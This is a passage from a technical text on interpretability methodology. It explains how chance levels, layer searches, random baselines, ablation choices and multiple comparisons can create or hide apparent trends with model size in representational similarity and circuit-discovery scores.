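Intermediate sizes require new training runs, which should follow the same recipe as the rest of the suite. Suppose a continuous score rises by 0.60 between two models. If a model halfway between them in log size splits the rise into two steps of about 0.30, the growth is probably smooth. If a rise of 0.55 still falls within one half of the interval, the next model should go in the middle of that half.

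Repeating runs takes the most compute of any check, and a few runs may not be enough. With ten runs, a cluster with 30% of all runs will go unseen 3% of the time, but one with 10% will go unseen 35% of the time. Authors would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the smaller cluster. The ten runs available for each Pythia size up to 410M are therefore enough to detect a fairly even split, but a rare outcome could easily go unseen. Authors should plot every run as a separate point, because a mean with an error bar looks much the same for one broad cluster as for two narrow ones.

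*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking for a mechanism inside the model, and Berti and colleagues regard an identified mechanism as better evidence of emergence than any accuracy curve. Interpretability scores can therefore also be used as evidence that a jump in ability is real, but only if they pass the same checks. If researchers count a circuit as present when its score exceeds a threshold, the circuit may seem to appear suddenly at the same model size as the ability, even though both developed gradually.

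## Chance levels that rise with width and depth

Guessing gives 25% on questions with four options and 50% on questions with two. A student who scores 30% with four options and 52% with two has done slightly worse relative to guessing, although the score went up. The usual correction is

corrected score = (score − chance level) / (maximum − chance level)

which gives 0.07 for the four-option test and 0.04 for the two-option test.

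The *chance level* of an interpretability score is the value it takes when the structure it is meant to detect is absent. If the chance level rises with model size, the score will probably rise too, even if larger models contain no more of that structure. Replacing a cut-off metric with a continuous one doesn't prevent this. The best-studied case is *representational similarity*, which measures whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way.

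### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A *representation* is the list of activations that a network computes for an input at one layer. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks grow and become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. For their main evidence, the researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models.

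Two measures of agreement matter most in the debate that followed. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) starts with a table for each model, containing the inner product of every pair of representations. An inner product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. After subtracting the average representation from each one, CKA compares the two tables. It is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and lower the less they have in common. With the representations of n inputs as the rows of X for one model and Y for the other, the linear version is

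CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

For each input, *mutual nearest neighbours* finds the k inputs with the most similar representations in each model and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. It then averages these fractions over all inputs. If k is 10 and the lists for one image and its caption have three items in common, that input scores 0.3. This measure is local and uses less information than CKA, which is global because every pair of inputs contributes.

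### How width raises the chance level of CKA

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that a model's width and depth can both inflate similarity scores. For width, they consider two models with independent representations of widths d_x and d_y. Every coordinate has a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others.

The true covariance between a coordinate in one model and a coordinate in the other is zero. In a sample of n inputs, however, it will not be exactly zero, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x·d_y such pairs of coordinates, so the expected total is

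d_x·d_y / (n − 1)

This total is the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant that cancels. The denominator also grows with width, but more slowly, so the chance level is of order d/n when both models have width d. For normally distributed coordinates, it is roughly d/(n + d).

The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours, by contrast, does not depend on width. If two models are independent, each model's list of k neighbours for an input is in effect a random draw from the n − 1 other inputs. The two lists then share k²/(n − 1) items on average, or a fraction k/(n − 1) of each list.

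| Width of both models | Pythia model with that width | CKA by chance, 1,024 inputs | CKA by chance, 10,240 inputs | Mutual nearest neighbours by chance, k = 10, 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 70M | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 410M | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2,048 | 1.0B | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 6.9B | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

With 1,024 inputs, CKA between unrelated pairs of networks would rise steadily from 0.33 to 0.80 across these four widths. Using ten times as many inputs lowers the chance level, but it still rises with width.

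These figures are close to a worst case, because real representations vary much more in some directions than in others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average of CKA over random pairings of the inputs. For n inputs, it is √(p_x·p_y)/(n − 1), where p_x and p_y are the models' *participation ratios*, which measure how many directions the representations effectively use. The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. It equals the number of directions if they all vary equally, and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Two models that are 4,096 wide but have participation ratios of 30 would have an average CKA of only 0.03 by chance. Because width alone doesn't determine the chance level, researchers have to measure it for each pair of models.

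Width also inflates CKA when two models are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a case in which both models share a fixed fraction of each coordinate's variance. If that fraction is half, the true CKA is 0.25, but the value measured on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as width increases.

### How depth adds to it

Researchers seldom know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of the vision model with every layer of the language model and reported the highest score. If the models have L_A and L_B layers, that is the best of M = L_A·L_B comparisons, and the best of many noisy numbers is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

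μ + C·σ·√(log M)

where μ is the average score by chance, σ describes how much scores fluctuate around it, and C is a constant.

Suppose a vision model has 12 layers. Comparing it with Pythia 70M, which has 6 layers, gives 72 layer pairs, and comparing it with Pythia 12B, which has 36, gives 432. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 72 scores would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 432 would be about 3.0 above. Neighbouring layers usually have similar representations, so the real difference would be smaller.

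A deeper model offers more layers to choose from, which can raise the best score expected by chance. This hardly matters for mutual nearest neighbours. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the chance score has a standard deviation of about 0.001 if the inputs count as independent, so the extra depth would add less than 0.001. It matters more for CKA because the layers of a single model can have very different chance levels, and one of them may have an especially high level.

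### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues remove both effects by measuring how high the score would be if the images and captions did not belong together. Their procedure for a best-layer score is as follows:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the maximum.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
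3. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers again and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 200 and 500 times.
5. Put the original maximum and the shuffled ones in order and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest of 201 values.
6. Subtract the threshold from the original maximum and divide by 1 minus the threshold. If the result is negative, set it to zero.

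The last step applies the correction for guessing from the start of this section, using a high chance score instead of the average one. The same shuffles also give a p-value, which is the share of all values, including the original, that are at least as high as the original.

Shuffling preserves each model's representations, including their width and participation ratio, and breaks only the correspondence between the two models. The method therefore requires no formula for the chance level and works for any similarity measure.

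Step 3 has to repeat the search across layer pairs because the original score was the best one that search found. If a researcher instead compared the best of 72 independent layer pairs with a 5% threshold for a single pair, unrelated models would pass 97.5% of the time. Gröger and colleagues showed this problem using artificial models of 2 to 128 layers that had nothing in common. The raw maximum rose with the number of layers, and it still rose when they calibrated each layer pair separately before choosing the best. It stayed level only when they calibrated the maximum itself. Each repeat also needs to use the same shuffle for every layer, to preserve the resemblance between neighbouring layers. With separate shuffles, near-identical layers would count as independent attempts and the threshold would be too high.

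### What happened to the trend

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison on 204 pairs of models, matching each of 12 language models from three families with each of 17 vision models from five. They ranked the language models by how well they predict text, so the trend concerns capability, which is related to size but not identical. For each measure, they correlated this ranking with the similarity score.

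| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a radial kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The radial kernel replaces inner products with a function of distance, and the unbiased version has a formula that removes most of the inflation. Procrustes distance, another global measure, behaved like linear CKA on a smaller set of 48 pairs, and its correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

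Calibration removes much of the evidence that the global similarity between vision and language models increases as language models improve. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance at the 5% level on both the global and local measures.

Gröger and colleagues describe the trend in CKA as largely disappearing, but its correlation is still 0.45. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, so the cautious sample size for a trend in language ability is 12. With that sample size, the 95% interval for the CKA correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.81, so the global trend could be absent or strong. The local trend, measured by mutual nearest neighbours, is well supported, with a correlation of 0.84 and an interval of about 0.51 to 0.95. Both intervals are approximate because each correlation also includes differences between vision models.

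On this evidence, Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are. When they used a version of CKA sensitive to exact distances between near neighbours, most pairs of models were no more similar than expected by chance.

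They see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because full convergence would imply local convergence. They caution that similarity has no true scale to check against, so calibrated scores are evidence for or against convergence, but not proof, and that the shuffling assumes inputs are interchangeable. A dataset with twenty photographs of each of fifty buildings, for example, would need restricted shuffles that keep those groups intact.

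### Objections to the calibrated result

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a maximum can itself distort a trend. The threshold tends to lie near the highest chance level of any layer pair, and that pair may not be the one with the highest score. In an invented example, a small model's best layer pair scores 0.30 and every pair has a chance level of 0.05, so the calibrated score is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26. A larger model's best pair scores 0.35, also with a chance level of 0.05, but one unrelated layer has a chance level of 0.20. The threshold is then about 0.20, and the calibrated score falls to 0.15/0.80, or 0.19, even though the best pair's similarity above its own chance level rose from 0.25 to 0.30.

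In the LLaMA-1 family, this kind of calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. LLaMA-1 has only four sizes, and a correlation across four points must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant, so neither number is good evidence of a trend with size. The reversal is good evidence that the choice of procedure can change a trend's sign when the representations stay the same. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at mid-depth or at the end of the language model, calibrating CKA did not change the sign of its trend with size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

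The result for unbiased CKA doesn't fit this explanation easily. Unbiased CKA has an average chance level of zero at every layer pair, and by Shi and colleagues' formula its chance scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs. Subtracting a threshold should therefore change the scores little, yet the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Publishing the thresholds next to the calibrated scores would help show why.

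In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, which is that the local measure is not very local, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%. With so few candidates, a photograph of a car may have other cars as its neighbours in both models because nothing closer is available. Among millions of candidates, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model might find captions about the same make.

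Koepke and colleagues compared one vision model with one language model and increased the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million. The agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, whereas pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The falling chance level explains hardly any of this drop, since correcting for it changes the scores by at most 0.009. With a million candidates and ten neighbours, better language models no longer scored higher against the vision model. The trend returned when they enlarged the neighbourhood to 1% of the candidates.

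They also tested newer language models and found that agreement with vision models levelled off as performance on reasoning tests improved. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that vision and language models still agree much less with each other than with models of their own kind.

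Part of the original hypothesis survives. Vision and language models share a coarse arrangement of inputs, well above chance, and better language models share more of it, at least up to a point. Whether the overall geometry converges is unresolved, and the evidence points against convergence in fine detail.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling shows what a similarity score would be if two models had nothing to do with each other, but not whether a structure inside one model is a product of training. The natural comparison for that question is a network of the same architecture with random weights. Dravid and colleagues used such a network as one of their controls for recurring neurons.

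Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used five Pythia sizes (70M, 160M, 410M, 1.0B and 6.9B) and prepared several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a model in which random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
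- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings
- a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appears

In the control, a word has no consistent representation, so its features should be impossible to explain.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, at every layer of the smaller models and at regular intervals in the two largest. The number of features in each autoencoder was 64 times the model's width, with 32 active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 features per autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the text that activated it most, then used it to try to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above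 an incorrectly marked one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

The score rose with model size in every version except the control, which stayed close to 0.5. The randomised networks scored much higher than the control. They did noticeably worse than the trained network in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as size increased, and in the 6.9B model their scores overlapped with those of the trained network.

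Features are easier to explain in larger models even when the networks have learned nothing, which a researcher who looked only at the trained models would miss. Heap and colleagues suggest that the trend comes from autoencoder size, because features in a larger autoencoder can be more specific and therefore easier to explain. The number of features was a fixed multiple of model width, so it grew from 32,768 in the 70M model to 262,144 in the 6.9B model. Heap and colleagues did not test this explanation by holding the number of features constant across model sizes.

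A baseline at one size isn't enough to correct such a trend. The invented scores below follow the same pattern.

| Model | Trained network | Random network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Someone who measured a random network only at the small size would subtract 0.60 from the trained network's score at every size and conclude that the effect of training doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. With a baseline measured at each size, the effect falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The slope of the difference is the slope for trained networks minus the slope for random ones, so estimating it requires random baselines at more than one size.

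Trained and random networks can have similar explanation scores but different features, because the score alone doesn't show whether a feature detects a single word or an idea. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. For example, one feature in an untrained 6.9B model responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about sports coaches or shoes. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of them were still easy to explain.

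Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find more in trained networks than in random ones. Their evidence comes from only one model suite, and they repeated the measurements with several random seeds only for the 70M model. Scores rose with size in all three kinds of randomised network, but this finding is based on only five sizes.

The choice of random network also matters. On some measures, such as the overall magnitude of feature activity, networks with reshuffled weight statistics resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 networks did, probably because they kept the scale of the trained weights. Ding found that this scale changes with model size in Pythia. Reporting both baselines would show how much of a trend depends on weight scale. The published Pythia checkpoints include the step-0 networks.

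### Searching over heads, tasks and metrics

The depth effect appears whenever researchers report the best of several candidates and larger models have more candidates. Trott's measure of 1-back attention, for example, uses the best head in each model, out of 24 in Pythia 14M and 384 in Pythia 410M. If head scores were independent and normally distributed with the same spread in both models, the best of 384 would be about one standard deviation higher than the best of 24. The number of heads alone could then explain Trott's total rise of roughly ten percentage points if the standard deviation of head scores were ten percentage points.

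An untrained baseline may not reveal the effect of having more heads, because untrained heads probably all score about the same. A better check is to draw 24 heads at random from each model, take the best score, and average it over many draws. If the average still rises with model size, the number of heads doesn't explain the trend. If it stops rising, the larger model does have a stronger best head, but only because it has more heads.

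Researchers can avoid searching over layers by fixing the layer in advance, as Shi and colleagues did. They can also choose the best layer using half of the inputs and report its score on the other half. Splitting the inputs this way removes the advantage of picking a layer that scored well by luck, but not differences in chance level between layers. Halving the inputs also raises the chance level of CKA. At a width of 1,024, it would rise from 0.50 with 1,024 inputs to 0.67 with 512.

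Trying several tasks or metrics calls for a correction for *multiple comparisons*. Three common methods differ in strictness. Bonferroni's method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 5% divided by the number of tests remaining, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both limit the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Gröger and colleagues applied across their model pairs, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a threshold for each, equal to its rank times 5% divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

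Suppose that a study tests five interpretability scores for a trend:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four of the five trends are significant without a correction. One remains significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. A paper whose main conclusion depends on a single trend should use Holm, which always yields at least as many significant results as Bonferroni with the same protection against false positives. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad survey in which a few false findings would do little harm.

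A suite of models can be too small for any trend to pass these corrections. With five model sizes, a perfect rise has a p-value of 1/120, or 0.0083, which is the smallest that any test based on reordering the sizes can give. Bonferroni's limit is also 0.0083 for six scores and is lower for seven, so a study that tries seven scores on five models can't pass such a test, even if one score rises perfectly.

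Related scores need a milder correction, which can follow the same logic as the best-layer calibration. The researchers shuffle the model sizes, using the same shuffle for every score, and record the strongest trend across all scores. After many shuffles, the strongest real trend is significant if no more than 5% of the recorded trends are at least as strong. Seven versions of nearly the same score then count as little more than one test, while seven unrelated scores get almost the full correction. If the models come from several families, researchers should shuffle sizes only within each family, since differences between families could otherwise look like an effect of size. The calculation must include every score the researchers tried, even those they left out of the paper.

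## Comparing attribution scores between architectures

Correcting for chance gives a score the same zero point in every model, but one unit of the score can still mean different things in different models. This is a particular problem with the attribution scores that researchers use to find circuits. If a head in a small model and a head in a large one both score 1, they aren't necessarily equally important. The importance of a head with that score depends on how large the total effect is, how many components contribute to it and what the researchers replaced each head's activations with.

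### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

*Activation patching* measures a component's contribution by replacing its activation with one from another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
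2. In the corrupted run, it processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but one component takes its saved clean activation.

If D is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", then

effect = D(patched) − D(corrupted)

share of total = effect / (D(clean) − D(corrupted))

A share of 1 means that restoring this one component fully restores the clean result.

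Patching needs a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which D changes as each activation changes:

effect ≈ (a(clean) − a(corrupted)) · ∂D/∂a

Here a is the component's list of activations, the gradient comes from the corrupted run, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Scoring any number of components takes only two forward runs and one backward pass. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) scores a connection the same way, using the sender's activations and the gradient at the receiver's input.

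The estimate is exact only if D changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. For example, two models could both have an estimate of 1.0. If the rate falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.8 in the smaller model and from 1.0 to 0 in the larger one, the true effects are 0.9 and 0.5. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

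### Units and the size of the total effect

An effect of 1 logit is 50% of a total logit difference of 2 but 17% of a total difference of 6. If the logit difference between right and wrong answers is larger in larger models, a component's raw effect can therefore rise with model size while its share of the total falls.

Measuring effects in probability doesn't solve this, because the same contribution looks smaller in a model that is already confident. With two possible answers, adding 1 to the logit difference raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises 95% only to 98%.

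Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested this on *indirect object identification* (IOI), where a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, has two heads that noticeably reduce its performance on this task. In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, which was too small to stand out from the other heads, though it did stand out when measured by logit difference. The limit depends on how much the corruption lowers the answer's probability in each model, so such heads could seem to appear or disappear as model size changes.

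### The number of components

Every component in a transformer can read the outputs of all the components in earlier layers, so connections grow roughly with the square of the number of components. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP within a layer run in parallel and don't read from one another. With L layers and m components per layer, the number of connections is

m²·L(L − 1)/2 + 2mL + 1

The first term counts connections between layers. The rest are connections from the input and to the output.

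Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, and the edge counts they report agree with this formula. The table combines those counts with the average share of edges in their circuits.

| Model | Components | Edges | Top 1% of edges | Share of edges in the circuit | Circuit edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 54 | 1,324 | 13 | 30.9% | 7.6 |
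| 160M | 156 | 11,467 | 115 | 12.3% | 9.0 |
| 410M | 408 | 80,581 | 806 | 4.4% | 8.7 |
| 1.0B | 144 | 10,009 | 100 | 9.1% | 6.3 |
| 1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 806 | 2.8% | 5.5 |

The top 1% of edges is 13 edges in the smallest model and 806 in the largest. It is eight times as many edges in the 410M model as in the 1.0B model, which has fewer layers and heads. The share of edges in a circuit falls with scale, which Makou and colleagues describe as circuits becoming sparser. But the number of edges per component stays between five and nine, so most of the fall comes from the growing number of possible connections.

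The 410M and 1.4B models have identical graphs, so they are useful to compare. The circuit's share of edges still falls from 4.4% to 2.8%, but Makou and colleagues chose each model's pruning threshold separately, and the one for 1.4B was a step looser. According to their checks, moving the threshold by one step changes circuit size by a factor of two or three, which is enough to account for the whole difference.

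Rules based on the spread of scores have a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Suppose ten heads each have an effect of 1 and the rest have none. A further head would need an effect of about 0.58 to pass in Pythia 160M, which has 144 heads, but only 0.17 in Pythia 12B, which has 1,440.

### What replaces the activation

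Researchers often test a circuit by *ablating* everything outside it, which means replacing the activations there to remove the information they carry. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on another prompt, known as *resampling*. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method.

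They then retested a published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit's reported *faithfulness* was 87%, meaning that the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference. Replacing ablated activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Faithfulness also varied with the order of the names in the sentence and the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

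Whether faithfulness was averaged before or after dividing also mattered. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, while the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives a faithfulness of 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. These percentages become extreme when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Small models probably have near-zero differences on more prompts, so this choice alone could create a trend with model size.

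Different replacements can also correspond to different questions. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only token positions. Zeroing the edge destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling preserves the information because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge isn't needed. When they used resampling both to find the circuit and to define the correct one, all three discovery methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

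The choice of corrupted prompt has comparable effects. Zhang and Nanda found that, in GPT-2 XL, corrupting a prompt with random noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as substituting a similar word. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in normal use. In another model, substitution gave sharper peaks on some arithmetic tasks, so no fixed factor converts scores from one method to the other.

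### Backups and other architectural differences

A backup component can hide the effect of removing another component. Suppose a head contributes 2 logits, but another head adds 1.5 when the first is removed. The output then falls by only 0.5 logits. If larger models have more backups, scores based on removing components will fall with model size even if each component contributes as much as it does in smaller models.

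A head's patching score can depend on the direction of patching. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, removing one from a clean run has no effect, while restoring one in a corrupted run has the full effect. If both heads are necessary, removing one has the full effect and restoring one has none. Reporting both directions would help distinguish redundant heads from unimportant ones.

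Between model families, there may be no matching component to compare:

- In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, which are the vectors that determine what a head attends to and what it copies. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight such sets, so patching one set changes four heads.
- A gated MLP multiplies two lists of numbers to produce its neurons' outputs. Researchers can patch either list or the product, whereas GPT-2 has only one list to patch.
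- In GPT-2, an MLP reads the heads in its own layer. In Pythia it doesn't, so those edges have no counterpart.
- A tokenizer may represent the answer to a sum as one token in one model and two in another, and an attribution score for the first token then covers only part of the answer.

Even within one model, the number of edges depends on how researchers draw the graph. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges if each head has one input, and 32,491 if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

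### How much a discovered circuit varies

Repeated analyses of the same model can also disagree. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing how EAP-IG combined scores and which replacement values it used reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086. This result is for a Llama model on a task that requires choosing a later year. On IOI, two variants of the method had an overlap of 0.071.

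EAP-IG circuits also change when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes an alternative, CEAP, and tests it on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about equally faithful. Different sentence templates activated different circuits, so some of the apparent noise may come from pooling templates.

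*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a competition on finding circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between repeated runs of its procedure on 100 classes of images. The 40 seeds in that test vary the search for a circuit but not the training run.

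Variation between circuits extracted under the same condition adds to the error term when estimating a trend with model size, and it may itself grow with size. Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits under each condition. In Pythia 70M, 68% to 73% of edges appeared in all three, compared with 21% to 27% in the 1.4B model.

### Circuits that look different but do the same thing

Makou and colleagues mainly asked whether circuits with different edges perform different computations. They used a copying task in which each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model should produce the sixth word. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common in Pythia's training text, or from a control mixture. Three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, in five models from 70M to 1.4B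 parameters, gave 75 circuits.

The researchers found the circuits using ACDC, which removes one edge at a time and leaves it out if the model's output changes by less than a threshold. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The share of a circuit's edges common to all five conditions fell from 73.7% in the 70M model to 27.2% in the 1.4B model. On this evidence alone, larger models seem to develop more specialised circuits for rare and common words.

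Testing what the edges do leads to a different conclusion. Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all conditions (the common core), added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. Edges specialised for one band should help that band most, but the average gain on the other conditions was 81.4% of the gain on the edges' own band in the 70M model and 97.0% in the 1.4B model. In models above 70M, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit. The researchers call this difference in structure without a matching difference in function *phantom specialization*.

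They also checked that their method could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token. A separate ablation test confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. In those six, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Each band's own edges still had a small accuracy advantage, between 0.016 and 0.029, in all five Pythia models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zero. That argument is weak, because zeroing left models of 410M and above with almost no accuracy to compare. When they used average activations instead, the advantage wasn't statistically significant, but in the three largest models it was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than with resampling. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this point, since the advantage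 is small compared with the total gain.

The same experiment shows how much a size trend can depend on the replacement values. The table gives the gain in accuracy on a band from adding that band's own edges to the common core.

| Model | Resampled activations | Zero | Average activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | +0.122 | −0.115 | +0.115 |
| 160M | +0.304 | +0.127 | +0.401 |
| 410M | +0.450 | +0.001 | +0.361 |
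| 1.0B | +0.513 | +0.001 | +0.427 |
| 1.4B | +0.756 | +0.004 | +0.141 |

The gain rises at every step with resampling, almost vanishes above 160M with zeros, and rises and then collapses with averages. The models and edges are the same in all three columns. Resampling has an advantage in this comparison because ACDC also used it to select the edges.

The discovery method matters just as much. When Makou and colleagues built EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as the ACDC ones, accuracy fell steadily with size.

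| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same number of edges | Edges EAP-IG needed for at least half the full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.5 times as many |
| 160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 2 times |
| 410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 3 times |
| 1.0B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3 times |
| 1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 5 times |

The ACDC column shows that much smaller circuits work well. Someone who used only EAP-IG could miss this and conclude that larger models spread the task over more connections. Gradient error may not be the only cause of the difference, because EAP-IG ranks edges independently and can select pieces that don't connect.

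Many circuit studies use a more lenient test, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. This test raised the common core's accuracy by 0.22 in the 70M model and by 0.85 in the 1.4B model. A likely reason for the difference is that the average component has about 24 outgoing edges in the smaller model and nearly 200 in the larger one, so the test restores many more unselected edges in the larger model.

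Makou and colleagues treat the 70M model as a boundary case because it performs the task poorly. Its accuracy ranged from 30% on the rarest words to 67% on the most common, while every larger model scored at least 92.9%. They suggest that its lower transfer between bands may come from noisier circuit extraction rather than a different mechanism. Across all five models, the transfer ratio rises by about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, but excluding the 70M model reduces this to about 3 points. The 95% intervals for both slopes include zero.

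Makou and colleagues say that five models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of graph shape, task accuracy and redundancy. They also warn against pooling circuits from models of different sizes. Across all the circuits, the share of common edges correlated at 0.96 with the share of the model's edges in the circuit, but within individual models the average correlation was 0.01. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement again found different circuits that worked almost equally well across frequency bands. It did not reproduce the finding that circuits for rarer words are larger, so that pattern may be specific to the copying task.

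### What the remedies cost

Dividing by the total effect removes the difference in logit scale. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also subtract the result with every component ablated:

faithfulness = (D(circuit) − D(empty)) / (D(full) − D(empty))

Subtracting the empty circuit's logit difference from both the numerator and the denominator can change which model scores higher. Suppose a small model has logit differences of 2 for the full model, 1 for the circuit and −2 for the empty circuit, while a large model has 6, 4 and 0. The simple ratio D(circuit)/D(full) is 50% for the small model and 67% for the large one, but faithfulness, which includes the subtraction, is 75% for the small model and 67% for the large one. Normalising also discards the absolute size of the effect, and the ratio becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

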